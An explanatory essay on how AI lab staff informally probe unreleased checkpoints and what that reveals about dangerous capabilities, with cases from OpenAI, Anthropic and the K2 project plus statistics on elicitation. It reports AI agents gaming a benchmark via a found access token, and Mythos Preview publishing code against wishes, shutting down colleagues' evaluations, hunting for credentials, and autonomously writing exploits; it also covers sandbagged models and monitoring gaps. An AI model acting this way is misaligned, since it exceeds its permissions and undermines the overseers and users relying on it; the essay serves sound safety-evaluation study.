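# Informal testing of AI models during training, and what it means for detecting dangerous capabilities

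## Checkpoints, and the ways people at a lab come to test them

Informal testing during training happens when people at the company building an AI model try things on an unfinished copy, with no test plan and nobody waiting for the result. A researcher may want to see whether a change to the training data helped. An engineer may paste in a software bug that the previous model couldn't fix. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often called labs, also run planned safety tests, which look for abilities that could cause great harm, such as help with making a biological weapon. Those tests take time to prepare and run, whereas people can start typing prompts as soon as a copy of the model exists, so informal testing can produce the first sign of a dangerous ability.

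### How labs build a large model

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Training is the long process of adjusting the weights. Commercial labs disclose little about their training, so the stages are easier to follow in a university project. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented six open models and published 380 copies saved during their training. The largest model has about 375 billion weights and trails the best commercial models on most tests.

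In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and this stage took most of the computing power. In mid-training, the team continued this process on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including much longer documents and records of AI agents (models that use software tools over many steps). Frontier models, the most capable of their day, now include a mid-training stage, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), although developers have published little about how they build it.

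Post-training turns the text predictor into something that follows instructions and finishes tasks. One method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, for instance on a sealed-off computer or with a search engine, a program scores the outcome, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Another is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked demonstrations. The K2 Team used both on its largest model. It trained five specialised versions by reinforcement learning, merged them into one, and finished with fine-tuning. These training runs took 13.3 days.

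A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. Developers save them mainly so they can go back if training goes wrong. The K2 Team saved one every 250 steps, or about 1,800 over 450,000 steps of pretraining. On 40 occasions, the team went back to a checkpoint older than the latest one, nearly always after a sudden jump in the training error. Each checkpoint is also a complete model, so anyone who has access to the file and the hardware to run it can prompt it, even if it comes from a branch of training that the lab later discards.

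Labs also make variants of their models. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which reports its tests of that model, Anthropic calls checkpoints "snapshots" and mentions a "helpful only" version that has no safeguards. It is easy to confuse a checkpoint still in training with a finished model that only the lab's staff use, or with a released model that outsiders can use. A release candidate is a late checkpoint that the lab may decide to release.

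### What a prompt brings out at each stage

A raw pretrained checkpoint continues the text it is given, so it may answer a question or add more questions, as if writing an exam. It has had no training in refusing requests and little in holding a conversation, so a bad answer is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of members' practices from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, similarly cautions that results on benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) might not be informative before fine-tuning.

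Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods: better prompts, better settings, further training on the kind of task in question, ways around the safeguards, and "scaffolding", which is software that gives the model tools and feeds results back to it. A person who types a few prompts into a new checkpoint has done almost none of this. The institute considers it an open question how much of a system's full ability any evaluation can elicit.

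Checkpoints from the middle of post-training can mislead in a different way, and *K2-Horizon* has unusually good data on this. The team ran its largest model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent must carry out in a live computer terminal. The pass rate was 37.8% at the end of mid-training, 46.1% after reinforcement learning and merging, and 70.2% at release. Some behaviour was worse at the middle checkpoint than before reinforcement learning. The test software accepts commands only in a particular format, and the number of responses it rejected per attempt rose from 1.49 to 3.26, then fell to 0.11 at release. The middle checkpoint also got stuck sending repeated interrupt commands in 11.6% of attempts, which the final fine-tuning almost eliminated. Someone who tried that checkpoint for an afternoon would have seen an agent that made formatting errors and sometimes got stuck,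 about nine days of training before it became a strong one. We can't tell from the scores how much of the later gain came from ability already present in the weights, because the fine-tuning covered 330 billion tokens and could have taught the model much more than formatting.

Scores also rise unevenly. Across the four parts of mid-training, the model's results on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, went from 70.7 to 78.0, then 78.1, then 84.9. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, they barely moved (89.1 to 89.5). On a set of short programming problems, they rose, fell and rose again. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* found that scores taken before post-training did not reliably track results after it. The developers judged their mid-training choices by giving each candidate a short, fixed course of fine-tuning and testing the result. A lab may therefore have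 to train a checkpoint a little further to learn how it will perform after post-training.

A release candidate behaves much as the product will, including when it refuses requests, so it is the right version for testing safeguards. But its refusals make it a poor version for detecting hidden knowledge, because a model that declines to answer a question about a pathogen may still contain the answer. This is one reason to have a helpful-only version, which Anthropic uses in part of its catastrophic risk analysis.

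### Four kinds of contact

Automatic benchmark runs are the most routine kind of test. Software runs a fixed set of tasks on a checkpoint, on a schedule or after each stage of training, and stores the scores. The K2 Team did this at every model size after each part of mid-training. Developers use the results to improve the model. Some labs also use the runs as an alarm. The Frontier Model Forum calls these measures "leading indicators" and says that if a score in an area relevant to risk jumps well beyond the pattern of earlier models, it may warrant immediate investigation. In April 2025 the forum noted that some developers had begun to build live dashboards for this, but that the practice was not yet established.

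A score doesn't show how the model earned it, so detecting cheating can require reading the transcripts. The K2 Team had another model review the transcripts of the 712 attempts behind the 70.2% figure, and it flagged 24 of the 500 passes as cheating. In one of them, the agent accidentally destroyed the data it was supposed to recover, came across an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub, found the task in a public repository and downloaded the solution.

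Informal probing also comes from wanting to know more than a score shows. Staff try prompts or tasks on a checkpoint out of curiosity or in the course of their work, at any time from the first usable copy onwards. There is no fixed scoring, and the only record is what the company's systems log and what the person chooses to keep, perhaps a screenshot or a message to a colleague. By definition, nobody has a duty to report the result, so no one is obliged to act on it.

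Labs publish very little about informal probing, and much of the evidence is indirect. *Auriel's RL Pet Peeves* is a rare first-person account. Auriel, a practitioner whose work includes Google's Gemini models, describes having "eyeballed thousands of trajectories", the step-by-step records of what a model did. Reading these records is close to probing, though it doesn't involve choosing the prompts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card includes an "Impressions" section of outputs that staff collected over weeks of testing. Staff picked them for being striking, revealing or amusing, so they are proof that the testing took place but little evidence of how often it turned up anything that mattered for safety.

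Better data exist on people outside the labs. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people about "vibe-testing", meaning judging a model by using it directly with one's own prompts. Of these, 82% had done it, most often with tasks from their own work, and 86% had met a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The researchers admit in a footnote that they chose two of the models for their analysis this way. They also rewrote standard coding problems to suit particular kinds of user and had other models judge the answers from that user's point of view. In several comparisons, this changed which model was preferred. The survey recruited volunteers through social media and covered users in general, so it cannot show how common vibe-testing is among lab staff. Still, the findings make it hard to believe that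 people with earlier access and more expertise don't do it. They also suggest that two employees could try the same checkpoint and honestly reach different verdicts.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Employees give the model real work, such as writing code in the company's own systems. This can begin with an early version, before the lab has settled on the one it will release, and people disagree about where research ends and deployment begins. Before deploying a model internally, a lab may hold an alignment review to check whether the model acts against its users' or developers' intentions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) puts the period of internal use at weeks or months before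 a possible public release, and at least six weeks for Mythos Preview.

Work of this kind tends to leave more of a record than a casual prompt does. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI reports a simulation that drew on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, which implies that it keeps such tasks. OpenAI also monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools for misaligned behaviour, and describes this system as parallel to its internal one. Such monitoring is meant to catch a model that misbehaves, so it may not flag one that competently does something dangerous because an employee asked.

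What employees notice during internal use can still count as evidence. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet automate the work of its research teams, partly because it did not seem close to substituting for the company's researchers despite extensive internal use. Two months earlier, Anthropic had called reports from internal users "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable", but used them because the model it was assessing had reached the top of many of its objectively scored tests.

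Labs run formal evaluations to apply their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Each sets capability thresholds, levels of a dangerous ability at which the lab must have stronger protections in place or reassess the risk. One common threshold is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. The frameworks also contain triggers, which are events that require a lab to test, and the exact wording of these varies. A determination is the official decision that a model has, has not, or may have reached a threshold.

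A formal evaluation is a planned test with set tasks, scoring and a named owner, and its result informs such a decision. Most frontier developers assign these evaluations to a team separate from the one building the model, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and some write down their methods and scoring rules before they start. The AI Security Institute allows a few days for automated tests, one to two weeks for tests that need people to work on elicitation, and several weeks for the deepest studies with outside experts. At Anthropic, specialists document their findings, colleagues comment, and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

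Both formal evaluation and informal probing can happen during training. Anthropic, for example, evaluates several snapshots and considers trends during training, though most of the figures it publishes come from the final snapshots. The two activities can also look the same. In one form of expert testing at the AI Security Institute, a specialist starts from a goal such as "make a lot of money" and explores freely how far the model can get, usually trying each scenario only once. A curious employee might do the same, but the specialist has been assigned the work, and someone has to deal with the result. Without such an arrangement for early checkpoints, a lab may know a lot about a model's skill and very little about its dangers. In *K2-Horizon*, for example, capability tests began with the first part of mid-training, and the safety check came last.

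### Five questions

A session with a checkpoint is ungoverned to the extent that the answer to these questions is no.

1. Is access restricted? A lab can open a new checkpoint to everyone with a company login or keep it to a few named people. The Frontier Model Forum describes limits to "essential teams" as something developers may choose after a large jump in capability.
2. Is the session recorded? The record has to hold the prompt, the output and the exact checkpoint, or nobody can repeat the result a week later when the weights have changed.
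3. Must a finding be reported? An employee may be free to mention a surprising result over lunch and equally free to forget it.
4. Can a finding start a formal evaluation? A report may reach the evaluation team and still have no effect, if the rules tie testing only to a date, a quantity of computing power or a planned release.
5. Can anyone outside see it? In 2025 Stix and colleagues wrote that the governance of internal deployment "appears absent", and they acknowledged a significant information gap about what labs do with models in private. There has been some movement since. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise by an independent evaluator, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models at the time. Access to a model lets an outsider run new tests on it. To learn what employees had already found, the outsider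 would also need their records.

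## What staff have found by trying unreleased models

Evidence of what staff have found in unreleased models comes from a few people's written recollections, passages in Anthropic's reports on its own models, and press interviews. To show that informal testing found an ability first, we need to know both when someone noticed it and when a planned test measured it. Hardly any of these accounts include both dates.

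### OpenAI in the GPT-3 and GPT-4 years

In *Hackathons and Model Capabilities*, Andrew Mayne recalls that he and others at OpenAI sometimes explored a new model by connecting it to Slack, a workplace chat service, and inviting people to play with it. When they did this with the first DALL-E, which generates images, the group thought of far more to ask for than he could have alone. They also held hackathons, short events where people build something and present it. He writes that these were "sometimes the first time we ever found out" that a model could do a particular thing.

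GPT-3 produces only text, but text can describe a picture or an object. Mayne thinks he was the first to discover that one of the GPT-3 models could write Mermaid, a notation that software turns into flowcharts. He also got GPT-3 models to produce spreadsheets, vector drawings and files for a 3D printer. He printed the first of those files, a plain block. GPT-3.5 could build mazes and city-like 3D scenes. Later he ran GPT-4 in a loop, and it wrote about a hundred small apps, including internet radios and simple image editors.

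None of this was dangerous, but it shows that informal probing can find abilities nobody thought to test for. People wouldn't write a test for flowcharts unless they already suspected that a text model could draw them, but someone at a hackathon could find out just by trying it.

The same sessions also show that a quick trial can easily miss an ability. Mayne's model struggled to play tic-tac-toe until he redrew the board with no empty spaces and a grid made of dashes and vertical bars.

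Mayne does not give dates, say whether OpenAI had released each model when he tried it, or mention any formal evaluations. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, about three years before the first frontier safety frameworks, so there may have been no planned test for many of these abilities.

Mayne certainly made one of his discoveries before a launch. *The Uneven AI Frontier* describes experiments he ran while working on GPT-4's ability to interpret images. He took a short video, perhaps of someone exercising, cut it into still frames and gave them to the model together. GPT-4 could follow the changes from frame to frame and work out what the person was doing. He then used GPT-4 to write a simple program that did this for a whole video file. It worked, but was very slow on long clips.

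Mayne posted the idea in OpenAI's research channel on Slack. People there found it amusing but did not count it as true video understanding, because the model was only looking at a series of pictures. He suggested mentioning it at the launch, but OpenAI decided not to, partly because of rumours that Google was working on a model that could really process video. Google later announced video understanding and, according to Mayne, used the same method. His disappointment may bias his account, but he also says he tweeted about the ability when GPT-4 launched, which outsiders could check.

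The colleagues' reaction shows a risk of relying on informal findings. A staff member had noticed the ability, built a working demonstration and told the right people, but they set it aside because the method looked like a workaround. That is a reasonable way to choose what to announce, but it would be a poor way to judge a dangerous ability, since someone who wants to cause harm will not care whether the method is elegant. Mayne also regrets not spending longer on prompts that got a model to break a problem into steps. He felt they were promising but had too many other things to try.

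Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, reportedly tried to use the GPT-4 base model, the version before post-training, as a writing assistant. The model inferred from the text who was writing. When he simulated a conversation to get help with a draft, the character it produced kept insisting that the draft was by Drexler. A programmer reportedly gave the base model two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds it generated a link to where she stored her drafts, with her name in it.

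These are secondhand stories without transcripts or dates, and there is no sign that either person worked at OpenAI. Drexler has published a lot, so the model had probably seen his writing during training. It is unknown whether OpenAI had tested for this ability. Still, the stories are plausible, because guessing who wrote a text helps a model predict how it will continue. Developers train chat models to avoid bold guesses, so an evaluation that gives set tasks to the finished assistant could miss this ability. Someone could misuse it to identify an anonymous writer or tailor a fraudulent message.

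Comparable accounts from other labs are hard to find. Google DeepMind staff, for example, do not seem to have publicly described discovering an ability by chance in an unreleased model. That may have more to do with what employees are free to publish than with how often such discoveries happen.

### o3 and the location of photographs

OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, in mid-April 2025. It turned out to be very good at working out where a photo was taken, as players do in GeoGuessr, a game built on Google's street pictures. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* opens its discussion of o3 with the best-known example, a beach photo from the journalist Kelsey Piper.

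Users found o3's skill at guessing where photos were taken within days of its release, before Piper's post made it famous. BGR (2025) reported on 17 April that users were already discovering it, and PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) followed a day later. *ChatGPT Can Now Guess the Location of Photos With Stunning Accuracy* (2025), also from 18 April, pointed out that the ability had existed for a while and that o3 was making it popular. Goedecke is therefore wrong to write, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, that nobody noticed the skill in the two weeks between o3's release and Piper's post.

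People ran increasingly careful tests of how well o3 could identify where a photo was taken. Willison tried a photo of an ordinary street near his home in California, and found that he first had to turn off ChatGPT's memory so the model couldn't use information from earlier conversations. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* reports a match in which o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player, over five rounds. Patterson also planted false coordinates in the image files, and o3 pointed out that they did not match the scene. Readers of Astral Codex Ten had mixed results, which the blog collected in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. The model did best on places that tourists photograph a lot. It guessed that a theme park in New Jersey was in Southern California, 3,800 kilometres away.

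Goedecke later ran o3 on 200 photos. With a simple request, its median error was 83 kilometres, and it came within 100 kilometres on 109 of the photos. The long prompt Piper had developed, which many people credited for the results, did slightly worse, with a median error of 102 kilometres. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, had median errors of about 160 kilometres with the simple request. So an ability found in one model may be weaker in its successors, even when they are better overall.

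Goedecke spent about six hours and $15 on this, with another model doing most of the work. OpenAI could have run a similar test before the release, and perhaps it did. None of these accounts shows what OpenAI's staff had noticed or what its planned tests covered. The staff may have missed the skill, or noticed it and not thought it worth announcing, as happened with GPT-4 and video. PC Gamer's *There's no need to overshare on social media* warned of a real risk, that strangers could use the models to find out where people live. But the case is weak evidence about probing inside a lab, because users of a released product made the discovery public.

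### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is the most important case because the ability staff found was dangerous. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to search overnight for software flaws that would let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. The next morning they had a complete, working exploit, a program that takes advantage of such a flaw.

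The account is only a sentence or so in a long technical post. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many engineers tried this, when they did it, how often the model failed, or which version they used. Staff began using the model about six weeks before the announcement, so the engineers could have tried it on the first night or long after Anthropic's security specialists had finished their main tests. It is also unclear whether the engineers acted on their own initiative. The post does not show that informal probing found the skill first, although it is easy to read it that way.

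Planned tests showed the same jump in ability. Anthropic had earlier asked its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. Anthropic also regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. A routine run of this test would have revealed the jump even if no engineer had tried anything overnight.

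The engineers' overnight requests showed that people without training could get a dangerous result just by asking for it. These benchmarks do not measure that, because they test what a model can do in a setup that specialists have built. This ease of use matters greatly for a safety decision, because it means many more people could misuse the model.

Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to do any of this. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Only a month earlier, they had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A lab that tests each model mainly for the abilities it meant to add, or that the previous model had, could easily miss a change like this.

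But Anthropic had some warning. In its system card, it writes that early indications during training suggested the model had very strong general capabilities. These worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use. Anthropic does not state what the indications were. They could have been benchmark scores or something an employee saw while trying a checkpoint, so it is unclear which came first.

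OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* reprints the opening of a Bloomberg report about Nicholas Carlini, whom Anthropic pays to look for ways hackers could misuse its models. He was at a wedding in Bali in February when the company opened Mythos for internal review. He tried it on his laptop between events and was staggered. Logan Graham leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a 15-person group that tests models by playing the attacker. "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different," he told Bloomberg, as quoted in Tangermann's *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic’s New Hacker AI*.

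Finding and reporting such dangers was Carlini's job, so his evening in Bali was less informal than it sounds. The interviews are therefore better evidence for letting experts explore a model freely and early than for informal probing. It is unclear from the interviews whether automatic tests had already produced similar results.

Exploration then became the main way of measuring the skill, because Mythos Preview had reached the top of most existing security benchmarks. A small team spent several weeks asking the model to find unknown flaws, using a prompt that amounted to one paragraph. Because the flaws were unknown, the model could not have been remembering published answers. It found thousands that looked serious, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand attempts on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. Outside experts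 reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) quotes Carlini as saying that he found more bugs in a couple of weeks with the model than he had found before.

It is less clear how much of this was new. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller models found some of the same flaws when researchers at AISLE gave them pieces of code containing those flaws, but the researchers already knew where to look. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told the magazine that the hard part was finding flaws in large bodies of code without help. Earlier models may therefore have had part of the skill, and better elicitation might have revealed it sooner. Mythos Preview also had limits. In outside tests, an early version failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial network and found no new way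 out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off computer).

Most of these claims come from Anthropic, which benefits when people think its models are powerful. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the company would have a serious credibility problem if the threats did not materialise. But Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and found it more capable than earlier models. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said it had held the model back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has since built models with stronger security skills, and it ranks Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 above all its earlier releases.

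### What everyday use of Mythos Preview revealed

The best-documented case of a planned check missing a problem concerns the model's behaviour rather than its abilities. The 24-hour review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, so Anthropic let employees use an early version in their work, and they ran into problems the review had missed. One employee asked the model to prepare some code, and it posted the result on a public website against the employee's wishes. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations, including colleagues', despite specific warnings to be careful. In other cases it searched for passwords and access keys that nobody had given it.

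Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions, and changed the training in response. It had good explanations for why the review missed the worst of them. Attempts to get around restrictions were rare, occurring in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. They tended to happen in long working sessions, which were hard to imitate in the company's automated tests. And a small group of testers could not produce the variety of tasks that the whole staff did.

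Employees noticed some of the behaviour, and software that reviewed records of the model's work also found some. In casual feedback, employees' clearest complaint about the final version was that it kept going when it should have stopped to ask, which Anthropic considers a milder form of the same problem. Reviewing records can be very slow. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic only discovered in August that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real outside system during a test in January.

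Staff can also overestimate a new model, even when they are experts at the company that built it. In the first weeks of internal use, staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic concentrated on positive claims, so it can't tell how often staff underestimated the model.

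### How the cases compare

The table shows how well each case supports the claim that informal probing finds things before formal evaluation does. Strong support would require a dated informal trial and a planned test that either came later or missed what the trial found, and none of the cases has both.

| Case | Who tried it, and when | Had a formal evaluation found it first? | Support for the claim |
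|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 flowcharts, drawings and 3D files | OpenAI staff at hackathons; unclear whether before release | Not stated | Moderate. Mayne recalls several first discoveries but gives no dates. |
| GPT-4 and video | Mayne, before launch | Not stated | Moderate. He found it early, and colleagues discounted it. |
| GPT-4 base model and authorship | Drexler and a programmer; date unknown | Unknown | Weak. Both stories are secondhand. |
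| o3 and photo location | Users, within days of release | Unknown | Weak. It reveals little about what staff had seen. |
| Mythos Preview, first hours | Anthropic's security specialists, on an early internal version | Not stated | Moderate. The signal came fast, but testing was their job. |
| Mythos Preview, overnight exploits | Engineers without security training, before the announcement; version not stated | Order not stated; planned tests found the same skill | Weak on timing, though good evidence that non-experts could use the skill. |
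| Mythos Preview, reckless actions | Employees at work, mostly with early versions | No. The 24-hour review missed the worst of them | Moderate. Internal use exposed them, with help from monitoring. |
| Mythos Preview, research contributions | Staff, in the first weeks of internal use | Not stated; later checks shrank the claims | Counts against relying on first impressions. |

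## How much a prompting session can show about a capability

A success that others can reproduce shows that a model has an ability. Failure, even over a whole afternoon, is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the tester may have used the wrong prompt, left out a tool the model needed or stopped too early. This difference matters most for dangerous abilities, because an attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once.

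### What a run of failures leaves open

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task in a fraction p of attempts, and that one attempt does not affect the next. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an ability appears in 1% of attempts, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 39% chance of seeing it at least once. With 300 attempts, the chance is 95%, but few people will type 300 prompts to check a hunch. Even a model that succeeds almost 6% of the time would fail every attempt in about one 50-attempt session out of 20.

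The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but prompts differ. If one prompt in a hundred works every time and the other 99 never work, a tester who tries 300 prompts picked at random has a 95% chance of finding one that works. Running a single randomly picked prompt 300 times gives only a 1% chance. When a prompt keeps failing, rewording it is usually better than repeating it.

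Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, gave each prompt its own probability of producing a harmful answer. The chance that at least one prompt succeeds is one minus the product of the prompts' chances of failure. They found that many prompts that seemed useless had a small chance of working. They used the ten most effective prompts in a small test to predict how effective the best prompt in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The forecasts depend heavily on which prompts happen to be in the small test, and they assume that later users will ask similar things. Still, the method gets useful information from failed prompts that a tester would lose by recording only that the model refused.

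### Why testers have to count their attempts

Successes can also mislead, because a model may guess correctly, find the answer online or exploit a flaw in the scoring, as the K2 Team's largest model apparently did on Terminal-Bench. How much one success shows depends on how many attempts it took.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain ability. A model with the ability would succeed in 20% of attempts, while a model without it would produce something that looks like a success in 0.5% of attempts. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to others.

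Suppose testers have 1,000 suspicions of this kind, of which 100 are correct and 900 are false alarms. If they test each with a single attempt, the 100 real abilities produce 20 successes on average, and the 900 false alarms produce 4.5. The probability that a success comes from a real ability is 20 out of 24.5, or about 82%.

Suppose instead that the testers make 100 attempts at each, keep no record, and report only that they saw the model succeed. Nearly all of the 100 real abilities will produce at least one success, but so will about 355 of the false alarms (39%, since 1 − 0.995^100 is 0.39). The probability that a reported success comes from a real ability is now 100 out of 455, or about 22%.

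A screenshot of the success would look the same in both cases, so a lab has to log the number of attempts, including the failures. If a hundred employees each try something once and one of them posts a success, the evidence is as weak as if one person had tried a hundred times and succeeded once. A log also shows how many attempts succeeded. An ability with a 20% success rate should produce about 20 successes in 100 attempts, so a single success would nearly rule out a rate that high.

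If nobody kept a log, testers can fix this by trying again and counting the results. Two successes in ten new attempts would raise the probability that the model has the ability from 22% to about 99%. Failures are harder to interpret because their weight depends on how good the prompt is. If the prompt brings out a real ability 20% of the time, ten failures would lower the probability from the original 10% to about 1%. If it does so only 1% of the time, they would lower it to just 9.6%.

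### What distorts a session

Repeating an attempt helps against bad luck, but not against an error that is present every time. Many such errors make a model look weaker than it is. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's ability means little without a description of how the researchers tried to bring it out. It cites Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, as observing that models often fail without tools or supporting software and succeed once they have them. Sometimes better wording is enough. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) recall in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* that language models did badly on several tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, until other researchers prompted them to reason step by step.

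A larger budget can also reveal more, though it doesn't always. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), AI agents' success rose with the money and computing used per attempt on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but not reliably on BOTS v1, which tests defence. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score on BOTS v1 with roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. A failed hacking attempt on a small budget is therefore particularly weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

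An unfinished checkpoint may have a capability but fail to show it in a chat because it rambles, stops early or puts a command in the wrong form, as the K2 Team's model did halfway through post-training. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can instead check whether it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to a wrong one, without asking it to write anything. This works for questions with short answers but is much less useful for a task that takes an agent three hours.

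Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is. If a puzzle's solution was in the training data, the model can recite it every time, so even ten correct answers in ten attempts are weak evidence that it can solve such puzzles. The tester can change the details of the problem or choose one that nobody has solved, as Anthropic did when it had Mythos Preview look for unknown software flaws.

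Finally, the tester may be unable to judge the output. A programmer can check code by running it but can't tell a sound laboratory protocol from one that merely sounds professional, and so may raise a false alarm or dismiss a real danger. Even experts misjudge work in their own field, as Anthropic's staff did when they overestimated Mythos Preview's contributions to research. The questions can be faulty too. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes an automatic search for models' weaknesses, warns that ambiguous prompts and wrong answer keys can make a good response look like a failure.

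### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out

Park and colleagues tested whether an ability can exist in a model before ordinary prompts reveal it. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but no small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, a model had to learn that size and colour can vary separately.

The researchers then tried three ways of getting checkpoints from different stages of training to produce a small blue circle. The first was an ordinary prompt, which for these models was a set of numbers describing size and colour. The second exaggerated the prompt by asking for a stronger blue. The third added the part that corresponds to "blue" directly to the signals inside the model.

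The researchers repeated the training five times. In some runs, ordinary prompts began to work after about 8,000 training steps, and in others they never worked. The other two methods worked consistently from about 6,000 steps, and no method worked before that. When the researchers put the part of the final model that reads the prompt into earlier checkpoints, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same point as the other methods. The later training seems mainly to have connected the prompt to an ability the model already had.

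The gap between what a model could do and what ordinary prompts could get it to do grew when the training labels were incomplete. In one experiment with circles and triangles, the researchers hid the colour word in half of the labels for red triangles, then asked the model for a blue triangle. Exaggerated prompts worked after about 1,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. A model trained on photographs of celebrities still could not draw women with hats from ordinary prompts after two million steps, though the researchers could make it do so by changing its internal signals.

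These models are tiny and draw simple pictures, so their step counts can't be used to estimate how long an ability might stay hidden in a large language model. Park and colleagues call for more work on realistic data. Their experiments show that a competent-looking prompt can fail on a model that has the ability, but not how often this happens with dangerous skills.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but when given many attempts, the original models solved more of the problems at least once. The researchers concluded that the reasoning ability came from the original model, and that training made it easier to bring out. Some of the extra solutions may be lucky guesses,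 which become more likely with every attempt. The study also dates from April 2025, and longer training runs may add abilities that these did not. But if the conclusion is even partly right, someone who tries an early checkpoint once or twice will underestimate what the model could do after a few weeks of post-training.

A lab has the model's weights, so it can fine-tune the model as well as prompt it. Researchers sometimes train models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A tester without the password sees a weak model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a small number of correct examples as a strong way to recover the hidden ability. When a prompting session finds no sign of a dangerous ability, a short fine-tuning run is a much better check than more prompting.

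### How results change from one checkpoint to the next

Even a good prompt can work on one checkpoint and fail on a neighbouring one. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (May 2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues tested the published checkpoints of four open models, the largest with 70 billion weights. They wrote questions that a model gets wrong if it follows a shallow pattern. In one test, the model sees three sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and then has to work out 68 − 60. It answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the subtraction.

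The 32-billion-weight version of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 scored 81% on this test after training on 2.17 trillion tokens. Its score fell to 0% at 2.19 trillion tokens and returned to 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. At the K2 Team's rate of one checkpoint about every 8 billion tokens, the collapse and recovery would span only about five checkpoints. Two employees who tried the model a few days apart could have reached opposite conclusions, each correct for the checkpoint they used.

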